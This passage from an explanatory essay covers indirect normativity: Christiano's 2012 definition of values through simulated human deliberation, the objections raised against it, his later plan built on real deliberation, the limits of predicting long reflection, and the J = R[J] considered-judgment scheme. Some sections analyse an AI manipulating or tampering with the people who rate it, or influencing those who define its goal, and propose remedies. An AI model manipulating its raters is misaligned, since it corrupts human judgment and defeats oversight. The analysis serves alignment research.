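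Some people also like such questions because the designers don't have to settle what morality is. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a reader preferred Christiano's 2012 definition to a newer design for this reason. The copies can investigate whether there are objective moral truths, whereas an AI built on a theory of morality is stuck with that theory.

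But asking the copies still requires assumptions about mistakes. When Ana treats the copies' last word as her considered view, and ignores what they said in their third year or during a quarrel, she is deciding which conditions make her judgment reliable. Observing her behaviour could not settle that. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But people care about others who are hungry partly because they know what hunger is like. Perhaps the model should get hungry but make no decisions until it has eaten. Choosing between these options is partly an ethical judgment, though it looks like a technical detail.

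Moving the assumptions into a written description has some benefit, because Ana can read and change them. If values were inferred from behaviour, the assumptions might be hidden in the learning method. But Ana still has to notice which details matter, and she may be no better at designing a town than at stating her values.

### Christiano's definition of April 2012

Yudkowsky had left the central step vague. The AI would take in knowledge of Fred's brain, do what he called "something complicated", and produce Fred's volition. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, treats that step as a logical function and claims that when we ask what is right, we are asking for that function's result. Nobody had written the function down. Christiano tried to in a post on his blog, *Ordinary Ideas*, on 21 April 2012. He wrote most of the post while visiting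 Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

He gave two reasons for attempting it. The first was that people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time, even an imaginary person. The second was that an exact definition would let people make specific objections.

The first step is to pick out a person mathematically. Nobody has to understand how a brain works to do this. As *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes it, researchers collect high-resolution data about a real human, and the definition refers to the simplest system that would match the data. If *D* is the data and length measures simplicity, the model of the person is

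*M* = the shortest program that reproduces *D*

Infinitely many programs reproduce any finite record of Ana. One of them behaves like her until the record ends and then recites the alphabet for ever. The definition does not select that program, because the extra instructions for the switch make it longer than one that goes on behaving like Ana.

Christiano relies here on the same rule that fails in Mindermann and Armstrong's result, but he uses it for a less demanding task. He needs it to choose between programs that predict different behaviour, while they applied it to different explanations of the same behaviour. Scientists routinely use the rule as Christiano does. It can still fail if two programs match everything Ana did in ordinary life but make different predictions about what she would do after 600 years in a simulation.

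Critics worried that minds are fragile, so a small error in the model would produce nonsense. Christiano answered that fragility makes a person easier to pick out, because if most slightly wrong models soon behave in ways the real person doesn't, the data soon rule them out. This is persuasive for errors that show up quickly, but an error that makes a copy slightly more stubborn each century might leave no trace in the data.

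The second step is to put *M* in a virtual environment, where the person has access to a very powerful computer and can make copies of themselves. If Ana were the person, the first Ana could decide how many copies she needed, whether they should meet, and how long to go on, so the designers wouldn't have to decide on 100 copies. This leaves much of the set-up to someone who has time to think about it, though the designers still choose the room she wakes up in and what the computer can do.

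Christiano considered this second step the more important of the two and called it "explicit" extrapolation, because it derives a person's values from what the person would actually do in a favourable environment. He later thought the first step had never really been necessary.

The third step is the output. The whole definition is a program that takes no input, runs for an extremely long time, and returns one number, *U*. The AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible.

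The idea is that an AI can raise the result of a fixed calculation because the calculation can include the AI. Suppose that, after long reflection, the simulated people finish by writing a program that works out what the AI does in the outside world. The program returns 0.9 if the AI protects people and 0.1 if it doesn't. The AI can't alter the program, but it can make the result 0.9 by protecting people. The result depends on what the AI decides, just as a correct prediction of your lunch depends on what you choose to eat.

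The AI doesn't have to run the simulation if it can guess the result well enough. People can already guess, for example, that a person with centuries to think won't decide that everyone should be killed. One participant in the 2012 discussion explained the hope that an AI as clever as people could make such guesses too, perhaps by realizing that it could watch people or ask them. A weak AI could therefore start with this goal and improve its guesses as it became more capable. How good the guesses can be, and how much computation it would take to calculate the result instead, are separate questions.

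The participant who explained this hope also had doubts about it. To see that *U* is related to human beings, the AI has to work out where its own goal came from, and it was unclear whether every design could do this. If the AI also judges explanations of the world by their simplicity, it might conclude that it lives in a simulation whose makers have strange motives, and then reach different conclusions about what to do.

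Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* extends Christiano's approach to defining values. An AI designed to raise a person's idealized rating of the world still needs a way to assign probabilities to possible worlds and a theory of what it means for an action to bring one about. The article proposes defining a score for each action directly, which leaves those questions to the AI as well.

Ana can't learn from a number like 0.73 whether people in the far future matter. To question an oracle, she would keep Christiano's first two steps but change the third so that the copies end by writing her a reply.

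### Objections in the 2012 discussion

Readers of the forum LessWrong responded to the definition with some excitement. One welcomed it as a viable starting point for building a friendly AI, but wondered how capable the simulated person had to be. This reader thought a village fool would fail, and that nobody had shown an ordinary intelligent person would do better.

The powerful computer and the copies are a partial answer, since a person with unlimited time can study and have copies check each other. But if the person reasons badly, the copies may all reason badly in the same way. Another commenter later suggested that people should think enough in advance that the participants start out knowing the most important considerations. Neither answer shows where the threshold is.

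Ana's case is a little different because she asked what *her* copies would say. If they are too confused for the task, a prediction of their verdict is still a correct answer to her question, and she may not be able to tell from it that they were confused.

A second reader found the entire approach wacky. If a team of simulated researchers could solve the problem, the reader argued, real researchers might as well solve it now, and inventing the simulated team was like building a city on the moon to work on global warming. Others replied that nobody had to build the team, because the definition only refers to what the team would conclude. That answers the complaint about building it, but doesn't show that the AI could guess what a team would discover if nobody has discovered it yet.

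The third objection was that the AI might influence the people who define its goal, even though they exist only in a hypothetical calculation and it can't send them messages. They might try to predict what the AI would do with each definition they could give it. If they foresee that it would respond to a demanding definition by doing something terrible, they may choose an undemanding one, which gives the AI a goal that is easy to satisfy. The reader who raised this objection came to see it as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

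The main reply was that the AI has no such influence over people who don't listen to it. Their program should take no input, and they shouldn't simulate the AI while working out what they value. On this view, the AI is supposed to control how well the world scores, but not the people who decide how to score it.

Christiano didn't think the simulated people could keep the AI out forever. He said they would let it in once they were powerful enough, because to give it useful instructions they would have to think about what it would do with them. So the safeguard depends on the simulated people correctly judging when they are ready, and a mistake at that point could ruin centuries of careful work.

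Christiano's definition also inspired a different worry. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an unrestricted search through all possible future worlds for one that meets a list of criteria. Unless the criteria are perfect, the search will turn up some terrible worlds that meet them, and anyone who inspected these worlds would find them irresistible. If so, a Last Judge wouldn't help much, because the judge would approve these worlds too.

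### From imagined copies to real people

By the early 2020s Christiano had moved away from hypothetical deliberation. He now wanted an AI that keeps real people safe while they think about what they want, in whatever way they like, and gathers resources for them to use once they know. After a very long time, they would review what the AI had done and rate it from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning nothing morally relevant had happened, and the AI would aim for a high rating.

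Christiano had several reasons. An AI capable of seizing power might not be able to reason about the abstract program of 2012, but it would almost certainly be able to predict roughly how ordinary people behave, since it would need to do that for its own purposes. The simulated people in the old definition also lived so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or just different ones. Finally, he wanted nobody involved to be able to tell from their surroundings that they were helping to define the AI's values, because someone who realized this might stop behaving like the person they were copied from.

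Real deliberation brings back the problem of influence in a cruder form, because the AI in the new plan operates alongside the people who will rate it. If their conclusions determine its score, it has an incentive to tamper with them. Christiano's provisional remedy was to ask, at short intervals, how much of what a person valued at the start of the interval had been lost by replacing them with the person they were at the end. The fractions that survive each interval are multiplied together, and the result is multiplied by a final score between 0% and 100% for how well things turned out.

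Suppose Ana deliberates for 60 months and loses 0.1% each month. If she finally scores the outcome at 80%, the total is

0.999^60 × 0.8 ≈ 0.75

Now suppose that in one of those months the AI manipulates her so badly that only 1% of what she valued survives, and that the manipulated Ana gives it a perfect final score. The total is

0.999^59 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.009

Adding the monthly scores would let 59 good months make up for the bad one, but multiplying them doesn't. Christiano saw many problems with the formula and offered it only as a direction.

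A reader asked whether the AI could make many small changes that nobody would notice until they had added up. Christiano replied that the people who check each interval must understand whatever the AI understands about what is happening to Ana. They would need to recognize tampering, but they wouldn't need a theory of her values. He saw giving them that understanding as the core of the safety problem, and it remains unsolved.

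He was also unsure what to do about people who grow attached to the lives they have. Suppose a future Ana discovers that the AI made a serious mistake early on. If she reports it, the AI's reasoning will favour a different course of events, in which she never exists, so she may prefer to say that all is well.

The new plan depends much less on the AI's ability to predict. Even an AI that knows very little about what people will eventually conclude can guess that they will be glad to have stayed alive and kept their options open, and it can act on that guess while they decide. An oracle can't put off Ana's question like this, because she wants the answer before anyone has done the thinking.

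## Predicting a long deliberation without running it (from 2012)

An oracle could answer Ana's question by running her copies for a thousand subjective years, or by predicting what they would say without running them. Readers of Christiano's 2012 definition disagreed about whether the second method would work. Some expected an AI to be able to guess what the program would return, as people can. One reader replied that this was possible in principle but might fail in practice, and that if the AI had to run the program to get a usable answer, it might "eat the universe" for computing power.

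People often reason about what a program will output without running it. If you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you'll expect it to turn 7 into 14, though it might treat 7 as a special case. Reading the code can also be much faster than running it. A program that counts to a trillion and then prints "done" takes a while to run, but anyone who reads the code knows the output within seconds.

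One guess of this kind is that a person with centuries to think won't decide to kill everyone. Ana's question is harder because what she knows about herself doesn't favour either answer. That is also why she wants to consult her copies, so the easy predictions are mostly ones she doesn't need.

### What an approximate prediction would be

In a later online discussion, one participant thought it worth exploring whether an AI could predict the results of very long deliberation, but foresaw two problems. An exact prediction might take too much computation, and a valid "approximate prediction" is hard to define without first specifying the goal in some other way.

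A temperature forecast that is one degree out is nearly right, but verdicts about values have no scale for measuring how close a forecast came. Suppose the copies would write Ana a page in favour of equal concern for people in the far future, ending with a line that makes an exception for people who exist only as simulations. A forecast that left out only that line would be 98% correct by word count. Whether it was nearly right about values depends on how much simulated people matter, which is the sort of question Ana wanted the copies to answer.

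Christiano, who took part in the discussion, assumed that exact prediction was infeasible. His AI would act on its uncertainty about *U*, using probabilities as its approximation. An oracle can also give Ana a probability, but she still has to know what it means and what to do with it.

### What computer science rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, 2026), meaning any property, such as returning "yes", that some programs have and others lack.

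These theorems don't make Ana's question unanswerable. They concern methods that have to work for every program, and her copies form one particular program. The copies also stop after a thousand years, so someone with enough hardware could run them to the end. The important question is whether anyone can get the answer with less computation than a full run.

Also, no predictor can forecast every program's output in much less time than the program takes. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then returns the opposite answer, which would make the forecast false. But that program is designed to make the predictor wrong. Ana's copies would resemble it only if they could run the oracle and wanted to prove it wrong. They can't run the oracle with just a library, though the person in Christiano's definition, who has a very powerful computer,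 perhaps could.

For particular programs, prediction can work well. Sultan and colleagues gave language models 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition and asked whether each one always stops. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 0.98 out of 1 on programs that always stop and 0.97 on programs that can run forever, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Running the programs could not have shown which ones can run forever, because nobody can observe in a finite time that a program never stops. *CWM* (2025) makes this point in describing a model trained on records of program execution.

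However, when GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run for ever, it described the endless loop well enough to pass an automatic check only 41% of the time. The models also did worse on longer programs. Half of the test programs were no longer than about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and a model of Ana's brain would be enormously longer.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a reason to expect that brains in particular would be hard to predict without simulating them. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) presents his idea as the question of whether there is always a shortcut to the *n*th step of a system whose behaviour can be calculated step by step. Wolfram conjectured that in most cases there isn't, and called such systems computationally irreducible. According to *Free agency and determinism* (2021), he strongly suspected that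 the overall behaviour of the brain is irreducible. If so, finding a copy's exact state in year 1,000 would require simulating the 999 years before it.

Wolfram didn't define irreducibility exactly, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) argues that the simple version isn't robust. A predictor might avoid the system's own steps but go through others almost like them. The system would then fail the definition of irreducibility, even though the predictor saved no work. The conjecture also implies little about a system's coarse features. Astronomers predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms, and Ana wants only one word from each copy. The copies' verdicts might be reducible even if their exact thoughts in year 1,000 aren't.

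### Estimating an answer from a program's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that Christiano founded, studies a related problem for neural networks: how to estimate a network's average output without running it on many random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which describes its work in 2025, gives an example. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of disaster is then

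(10^−6)^3 = 10^−18

Someone who simply ran the system would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this probability. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total. This shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose Ana's copies would say yes only after rejecting three arguments, and rejecting one made them more sceptical of the others. Multiplying the three probabilities would then underestimate the chance of a yes.

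ARC conjectures that something like this is possible for any network, or any program with a time limit. There should be a method that uses a short explanation of the program's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

This would help Ana less than it seems to. The conjecture measures the time allowed in full runs of the program, so it doesn't imply that she could get an answer with less computation than one deliberation takes. ARC hopes to do much better when a program has a lot of structure, but it also describes cases where that is impossible. If an average depends on 1,024 effectively random calculations and there is time for only 512, knowing the structure helps only a little, because the other 512 results have no pattern to exploit.

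By May 2026 there was a modest proven case of such prediction. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (simple neural networks in which each layer feeds the next) with random connection strengths. It leaves open whether any such method can keep up with sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, and identifies trained networks as a key challenge. A long deliberation is like a network with many layers, since each year starts from the results of the last, and a brain that has spent decades learning is more like a trained network than a random one. The comparison is loose, but both differences count against Ana.

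A later overview of ARC's research describes a worst case in which someone scrambles a program so thoroughly that studying its code for any feasible length of time would reveal nothing beyond what running it reveals. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. ARC hopes to get around it by recording each piece of a network's structure as it forms during training. No such record exists for Ana's brain, although nobody deliberately scrambled it.

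### Three ways a thousand years could go

How much detail the oracle needs depends on how the copies' opinions change. Each year counts as one step here, and all the probabilities that follow are invented.

Suppose the verdict depends on getting every step right. The oracle predicts each step correctly with probability 0.999, and an error, once made, never cancels out. The probability that it gets the whole path right is

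0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is about 0.90 if each step is right with probability 0.9999, and about 0.00004 if each is right with probability 0.99. If each error instead reversed the final verdict, a second error would cancel the first, and with 0.999 a step the verdict would be right with probability (1 + 0.998^1000)/2 ≈ 0.57, barely better than a coin toss. An early critic of Yudkowsky's extrapolation raised this kind of sensitivity, objecting that a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect whether they came to trust it, and that the effects would grow from there.

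Now suppose that opinions drift back and forth. Each year, a copy who says yes switches to no with probability 0.01, and a copy who says no switches to yes with probability 0.02. If *p* is the probability that a copy says yes this year, the probability for next year is

0.99*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.02 + 0.97*p*

This stays the same when *p* = 2/3, and otherwise the distance from 2/3 shrinks by 3% each year. After 100 years, the chance of saying yes is about 68% for a copy who started at yes and about 63% for one who started at no. After 1,000 years, the starting point makes no measurable difference. By then each copy has changed its mind about 13 times on average. The oracle may be unable to predict when those changes happen, but it can still predict that about two thirds of the copies will end at yes.

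Whether that answers Ana's question depends on the voting rule and on whether the copies meet. If all 100 change their minds independently, the chance of a majority for yes is above 99.9%, but the chance that at least 67 say yes is only about one half. If they talk so much that they always change their minds together, the town behaves like a single copy, and the chance of a majority for yes is only two thirds.

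Finally, suppose that copies start undecided and never leave a position once they have taken it. Each year, an undecided copy settles on yes with probability 0.1 and on no with probability 0.1. After 20 years, only 0.8^20, or about 1%, are still undecided, so the other 980 years change almost nothing, and a longer deliberation wouldn't make the verdict wiser. The oracle needs to predict only the first two decades, but it may have to predict them in great detail, down to which book a copy happens to pick up first.

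### Which facts about Ana would help

Ana's past could show which of these descriptions fits her best. If she has returned to opinions she once gave up, her views probably drift. If she still holds whatever view she met first on most subjects, her views probably lock in. If a bad mood or a chance remark has ever changed her mind for good, the oracle also has to predict small events correctly.

A human life is too short to show much about slow changes of opinion. Suppose Ana has said yes throughout 40 adult years. If her opinion had a 1% chance of changing from yes to no each year, she would still have a 0.99^40 ≈ 67% chance of never having changed her mind. So her record hardly distinguishes an opinion that drifts from one that is fixed forever. The oracle also needs to know the rates of change. If it swapped the yearly chances of leaving yes (0.01) and returning to it (0.02), it would predict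 that a third of the copies end at yes when two thirds do.

A detailed model of Ana's brain might supply what her biography lacks, but nobody has recorded a living human brain in nearly enough detail. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to Christiano's definition on these grounds, citing the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong. How much a model's errors matter again depends on how opinions change. A slightly wrong model could be good enough if Ana's opinions drift and it gets the rates about right, but it is probably useless if every step matters.

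Facts about Ana also don't settle everything, because the copies in the town can change how their opinions develop. If they may edit their own minds, a copy who is proud of her conclusion could remove her capacity to doubt it. An opinion that would have drifted for centuries would then be permanent, so the oracle has to predict when the first copies will think of doing this.

### A probability for something that never happens

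A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nobody will ever run the simulation of Ana's town, so a 70% forecast about it needs another meaning.

If her description leaves the computer's random numbers open, 70% could be the share of possible runs that end in yes. If she fixes every random number, only one run is possible, and its result is as definite as a digit of π. The later overview from ARC treats probability in such cases as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The trillionth digit of π is either even or odd, but such a gambler would give a 50% chance that it is even because they don't know which.

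We can test the gambler by asking about thousands of digits and then computing them. We could test the oracle on real deliberations, such as a volunteer's month of reading. But good results over months would be weak evidence about millennia. If the chance of a switch is 1% each year, a person who says yes changes their mind in about one month out of 1,200. An oracle that wrongly treated all opinions as permanent would rarely make a wrong prediction in such a test, but it would be wrong about the thousand years.

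Reasoning from structure can also make a forecaster far too confident. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. A forecaster who treated the primality of *x* and *x* + 1 as independent would assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of neighbouring numbers that are both prime. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbours is even. The forecaster's probability did not account for the chance of having overlooked a fact like this.

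The oracle should therefore include its doubts about its own model. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that opinions drift, in which case a majority for yes is nearly certain, and a 40% chance that they lock in, in which case yes and no are equally likely. Its forecast should be

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

An honest oracle can report this 80%, and Ana can use it as she would a careful expert's hunch. She shouldn't treat it like an 80% chance of rain, because weather forecasters can check their forecasts against records of rainy days, while the 60% and 40% here come from the oracle's judgment alone.

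### The welfare of copies that an oracle runs

If the oracle can't find a shortcut, it might run the copies after all. Ana's question would take 100,000 subjective years. Getting results for all 1,024 ways of filling in the details would take 102.4 million subjective years, or about 1.7 million 60-year lifetimes. Someone in the 2012 exchange joked that an AI computing people's values might produce endless varieties of hell. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called harm to minds inside an AI's computations "mind crime". His examples include an AI that simulates people to study them and then deletes them.

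Philosophers disagree about whether such copies could suffer. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system's parts do, not what they are made of, so a copy that functions exactly like a grieving person really grieves. Others reply that simulated grief may hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Asking the copies wouldn't settle this, because an accurate copy of Ana would complain of loneliness on either view. The oracle needs the copy's loneliness to affect its words the way Ana's would.

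It is also unclear how detailed a model has to be before its welfare matters. In one online debate, a participant argued that we can learn what a person would do in a situation without putting a conscious copy of them in it, because the person can imagine the situation. Another asked whether imagining it isn't already a very simplified simulation. The friend who predicts your decision about the job has a simple model of you, and nobody worries that this model suffers. An oracle's model could be anywhere between the friend's and a full copy, and making it more accurate would tend to bring it closer to the copy.

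In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that sorts computations into "definitely not a person" and "don't know", so that an AI could run only those in the first group. Such a test could be useful without solving the whole problem of consciousness, since it can return "don't know" as often as needed. Nobody has a test that would put a detailed model of human thought in the first group. ARC is working on estimates that would avoid running Ana's mind in the ordinary way. But if they needed an explanation as large as the mind itself, it isn't obvious that such a test would put them in the first group either.

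Protecting the copies from suffering can change the oracle's answer. If a thousand years without her children would change what Ana thinks about distant people, an oracle that leaves out her grief is not predicting the conclusion she would reach. The conflict between protection and accuracy is mildest if Ana's opinions drift, because the oracle then needs only a few rates of drift and perhaps no copies. It is worst if every small event matters, because the oracle then needs a very detailed copy.

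Ana might agree to the experiment on her copies' behalf, and each copy would remember agreeing. That consent looks weaker after 300 years, when a copy may want to stop. If copies are free to leave the town, the verdict in year 1,000 will come only from those who chose to stay.

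## Assembling a considered answer from predictions of a person's next reply (mid-2010s)

In the mid-2010s, Christiano described a way to build something like long reflection out of short-term forecasts. A person can check a forecast of what she will say within a few days, unlike a forecast of what she would think after a thousand years. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he assumes a very powerful prediction algorithm and uses it to look for the "right" answer to any question. Nobody in the scheme thinks about a question for more than a few days, but people can consult predictions of their own answers to other questions, which is supposed to make their answers more considered.

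### A function that returns Ana's own answers

Suppose Ana has a few days to work on her question about people in the far future. She may read, write programs, run experiments or talk to friends. She can also use a function, *J*, which immediately answers any question she types in. Christiano represents questions and answers as files of up to one gigabyte, so a question can include many notes.

Ana might ask *J* whether distance in time matters morally in a way that distance in space doesn't, or whether her doubts are really about whether those people will ever exist. She then writes down her own answer. *R*[*J*](*Q*) is the answer she gives to a question *Q* when she can call *J*. Her answers to every possible *Q* define a new function, *R*[*J*]. Christiano thinks of it as an improved version of *J*, because Ana can call *J* as often as she likes before she answers.

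*J* reflects Ana's considered judgment if

*J* = *R*[*J*]

If she spent days on any question with *J*'s help, she would write the same answer that *J* returns. Her considered judgment is the answer she gives when she can consult her own considered answers to every related question. This definition is circular in the same way as an equation with the unknown on both sides, and many such equations have solutions.

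Chess shows how the circularity can be useful. To find out whether White can force a win, you try each of White's moves and ask *J* whether White still wins from the new position. If the answer is yes for any move, White wins. If the position is already checkmate, you report the result without asking. When *J* is right about the later positions, you are right about this one. Correct answers can therefore carry back from the end of the game, so your considered judgment can be perfect even if you are a weak player. But positions can repeat, and Christiano warns that a careless player may create a loop of questions, for which *J* could give any result even though the right one is a draw.

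*J* can also carry out long calculations, because the person can advance a calculation by one step and ask *J* to finish it. Ana could try to extend her thinking in the same way, by writing up her notes and asking *J* what she would conclude if she continued from them. A thousand years of thinking would be about 180,000 two-day shifts. The Ana on the last shift would have up to a gigabyte of notes from the others, but would otherwise be the same as she is today.

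### Why a solution exists, and why there may be too many

The equation always has a solution if *J* may answer at random. Suppose *J* answers a single yes-or-no question, saying yes with probability *p*, and Ana, after consulting *J*, answers yes with probability *g*(*p*). A solution is a fixed point of *g*, meaning a value of *p* for which *g*(*p*) = *p*.

Ana sees only the replies, never *p*, and a tiny change in *p* hardly affects how likely she is to see any particular set of replies. So *g*(*p*) changes without jumps as *p* changes. Because *g*(*p*) is a probability, the difference *g*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1. The difference also changes without jumps, so it must equal zero for some *p*. To cover all questions at once, Christiano uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which extends this argument to any number of probabilities. *J* is then a finite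 but extremely large table of probabilities.

The argument would fail if *J* displayed *p*. Ana could decide to say yes if *p* was at most one half and no otherwise, so no value of *p* would match her behaviour. *Fixed points and free will* applies Brouwer's theorem to an agent who hears the probabilities of its own actions, and it also requires the agent's response to vary continuously with those probabilities.

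Suppose Ana always contradicts *J*. If *J* always returned yes, she would always say no, and vice versa, so neither answer can be stable. Here *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, and the only solution is *p* = 1/2. The 50% reflects only Ana's contrariness and is no evidence that the moral question is finely balanced.

If Ana always copies *J*, then *g*(*p*) = *p*, and every value from 0 to 1 is a solution. She would fully endorse a *J* that always returns yes or one that always returns no. So her standing by an answer after consulting *J* is no evidence that the answer is correct. Carlsmith had made a similar complaint about people who endorse their own brainwashing, but here the problem arises without any tampering, because Ana's deference is enough to cause it.

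### Training the predictor

Christiano doesn't try to solve the equation directly. He keeps a log, *L*, of questions and answers, and uses a program, Predict, that guesses the next entry. *J*(*Q*) is its guess about what would follow *Q*:

*J*(*Q*) = Predict(*L* + *Q*)

When somebody asks a question, the program returns *J*'s answer. In 1% of cases, it also picks a training question at random. Ana spends a few days on that question with *J*'s help, and the program adds the question and her answer to the log.

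Ana therefore gave every answer in the log while consulting *J*. If Predict is perfect, *J*(*Q*) equals *R*[*J*](*Q*), which is the definition of considered judgment. Nobody has to run any copies of Ana, and each call to *J* takes one prediction. If people put 1,000 questions to the system, Ana can expect about ten three-day training sessions, or about a month of work.

However, a file of random bits is almost always gibberish. If one random question in 100,000 makes sense, a predictor could get every sensible question wrong and still be right 99.999% of the time. Ana may also behave oddly when a sensible question turns up. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds they spell out a question about scientific method has good reason to suspect a trick. *J* would be predicting what she says in that situation, which almost never occurs, so nobody could test the prediction.

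Christiano's repair is to train the predictor on the kinds of questions that *J* actually receives. The program puts a marker in front of each entry in the log. A 0 means that a question and Ana's answer follow, and a 1 means that only a question follows. *J*(*Q*) becomes Predict(*L* + [0] + *Q*). A training session now goes as follows:

1. The program computes *J*'s answer to the question that somebody has just asked.
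2. It generates a training question, *Q* = Predict(*L* + [1]).
3. Ana answers *Q*, consulting *J* as she goes.
4. The program picks at random one of the questions that *J* answered in steps 1 and 3. Then it tosses a coin. On heads it adds [0], *Q* and Ana's answer to the log, and on tails it adds [1] and the question it picked.

The entries marked 1 teach the predictor what people ask, and the predictor draws the training questions from what it has learned. If it learns well, Ana practises on the same mix of questions that *J* has to answer.

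Matching the mix doesn't protect rare questions. If one question in 1,000 concerns the far future, a predictor that is wrong about all of those can still be right 99.9% of the time. The scheme is also sensitive to how often Ana copies *J*. Suppose she copies it with probability *c*, and otherwise ignores it and says yes with probability *t*. Then

*g*(*p*) = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*t*

If *c* is below 1, the only fixed point is *p* = *t*, her unaided opinion. A little independence gets rid of all the arbitrary solutions, at least for a perfect predictor. But suppose the predictor's probability for yes is always too high by *e*. The solution moves to

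*p* = *t* + *e*/(1 − *c*)

With *t* = 0.3, *c* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.005, *J* returns yes 80% of the time. An error of half a percentage point turns a probable no into a probable yes, because Ana copies the error and the predictor then learns from her reply.

People do seem to defer to such help when they shouldn't. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, recruited 416 people to judge material such as factual claims and the plans of AI agents. In one condition, a model split each task into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The most common answer among three people was correct 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. On questions the model got wrong when working alone, accuracy was 21.8% with the help and 36.2% without it. In one set of questions about different cultures, the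 model had filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the help. The model also wasn't predicting the people it helped. The results are still relevant to Christiano's scheme, because a person in it has to resist *J* when *J* is wrong.

### Whether the person is capable enough

Christiano doubted that the process would help everyone. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, since the child wouldn't know what to ask or how to use the replies. Readers of his 2012 definition had raised a similar worry about a village fool.

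He replied that adults know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and have days to digest the answer. In chess, the four-year-old would still play terribly with *J*'s help, but an adult would probably play perfectly. So there may be a threshold of ability above which the process can reach good answers to almost anything, a property he calls universality. His later *Towards formalizing universality* leaves open whether large enough teams of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some effective reasoning is beyond human understanding.

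The chess example offers Ana only limited reassurance. An adult who knows the rules can recognize checkmate, so the questions end in facts the player can verify, but Ana has no comparable way to recognize a finished argument about people in the far future. She also can't tell from her own confidence whether she is above the threshold, since a four-year-old can be confident too. Christiano conceded that if there is no universality, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will fail as well, but he thought their considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than they are.

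The requirement is lower if the answers are only meant to guide a machine. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* argues that the reflection then only needs to be as wise as the machine, because the machine can't act on reasons it can't anticipate. This doesn't lower the requirement for Ana, because she wants the wise answer itself.

Experiments with language models show that self-consultation can help one system and hurt another. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code that splits up a long text and calls a language model on the pieces. If more levels are allowed, those calls can make further calls. On a test that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 43.9 out of 100 without such calls, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with one, two and three levels. Most of the calls went to a smaller version of GPT-5, so this wasn't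 quite self-consultation. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more programming errors, did slightly worse on average as the levels increased. Its score fell from 66 to 44 on questions about computer code but rose from 46.0 to 68.7 on a research task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the average decline to errors that spread into the further calls.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of this with two other open models. DeepSeek v3.2 found a number hidden in a text every time on its own, 85% of the time with one level of calls, and 70% with two. In one failure, the text contained invented "magic numbers", but the model listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from memory. Wang ran only 20 examples per condition, once each, and some errors were only in the format of the answer. Neither experiment involved people or values, but they show that adding consultation doesn't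 reliably make up for a weakness in whoever is consulting.

### An answer that spreads

Christiano's other worry was an answer *V* that he called a virus. Anyone who reads *V* while working on a question gives *V* as their own answer, so a *J* that answers every question with *V* satisfies *J* = *R*[*J*]. For Ana, *V* could be a philosophical argument so gripping that she repeats it whatever the question.

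He thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions, such as simple sums, without help and wouldn't reply with a manifesto. He worried more about milder versions. If someone asks *J* to search every possible argument for the best one, it may return the most persuasive one, which needn't be accurate. He suggested that Ana could ask *J* before each step whether the step might introduce an error, and before reading an answer whether reading it would lead her into a mistake. He compared this to computing with unreliable parts, where the crucial question is whether a correcting step removes more errors than it introduces. He suspected that careful people could remove errors faster than they made them.

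A small model shows what his intuition requires. Suppose Ana consults ten of *J*'s answers for every question, and each corrupted answer that she reads has a probability *s* of corrupting hers. If a share *v* of *J*'s answers is corrupted, the share of hers that is corrupted is

1 − (1 − *sv*)^10

When *s* = 0.05, each corrupted answer produces half a new one on average, and the only fixed point is *v* = 0. When *s* = 0.2, each produces two on average, and there is another fixed point at about *v* = 0.84. Checking answers lowers *s*, but the checks are also questions to *J*, so their answers can be corrupted too. If checking triples the number of answers Ana reads to 30, *s* has to fall below 1/30 to stop the spread. More checking could therefore make things worse if she isn't good at it.

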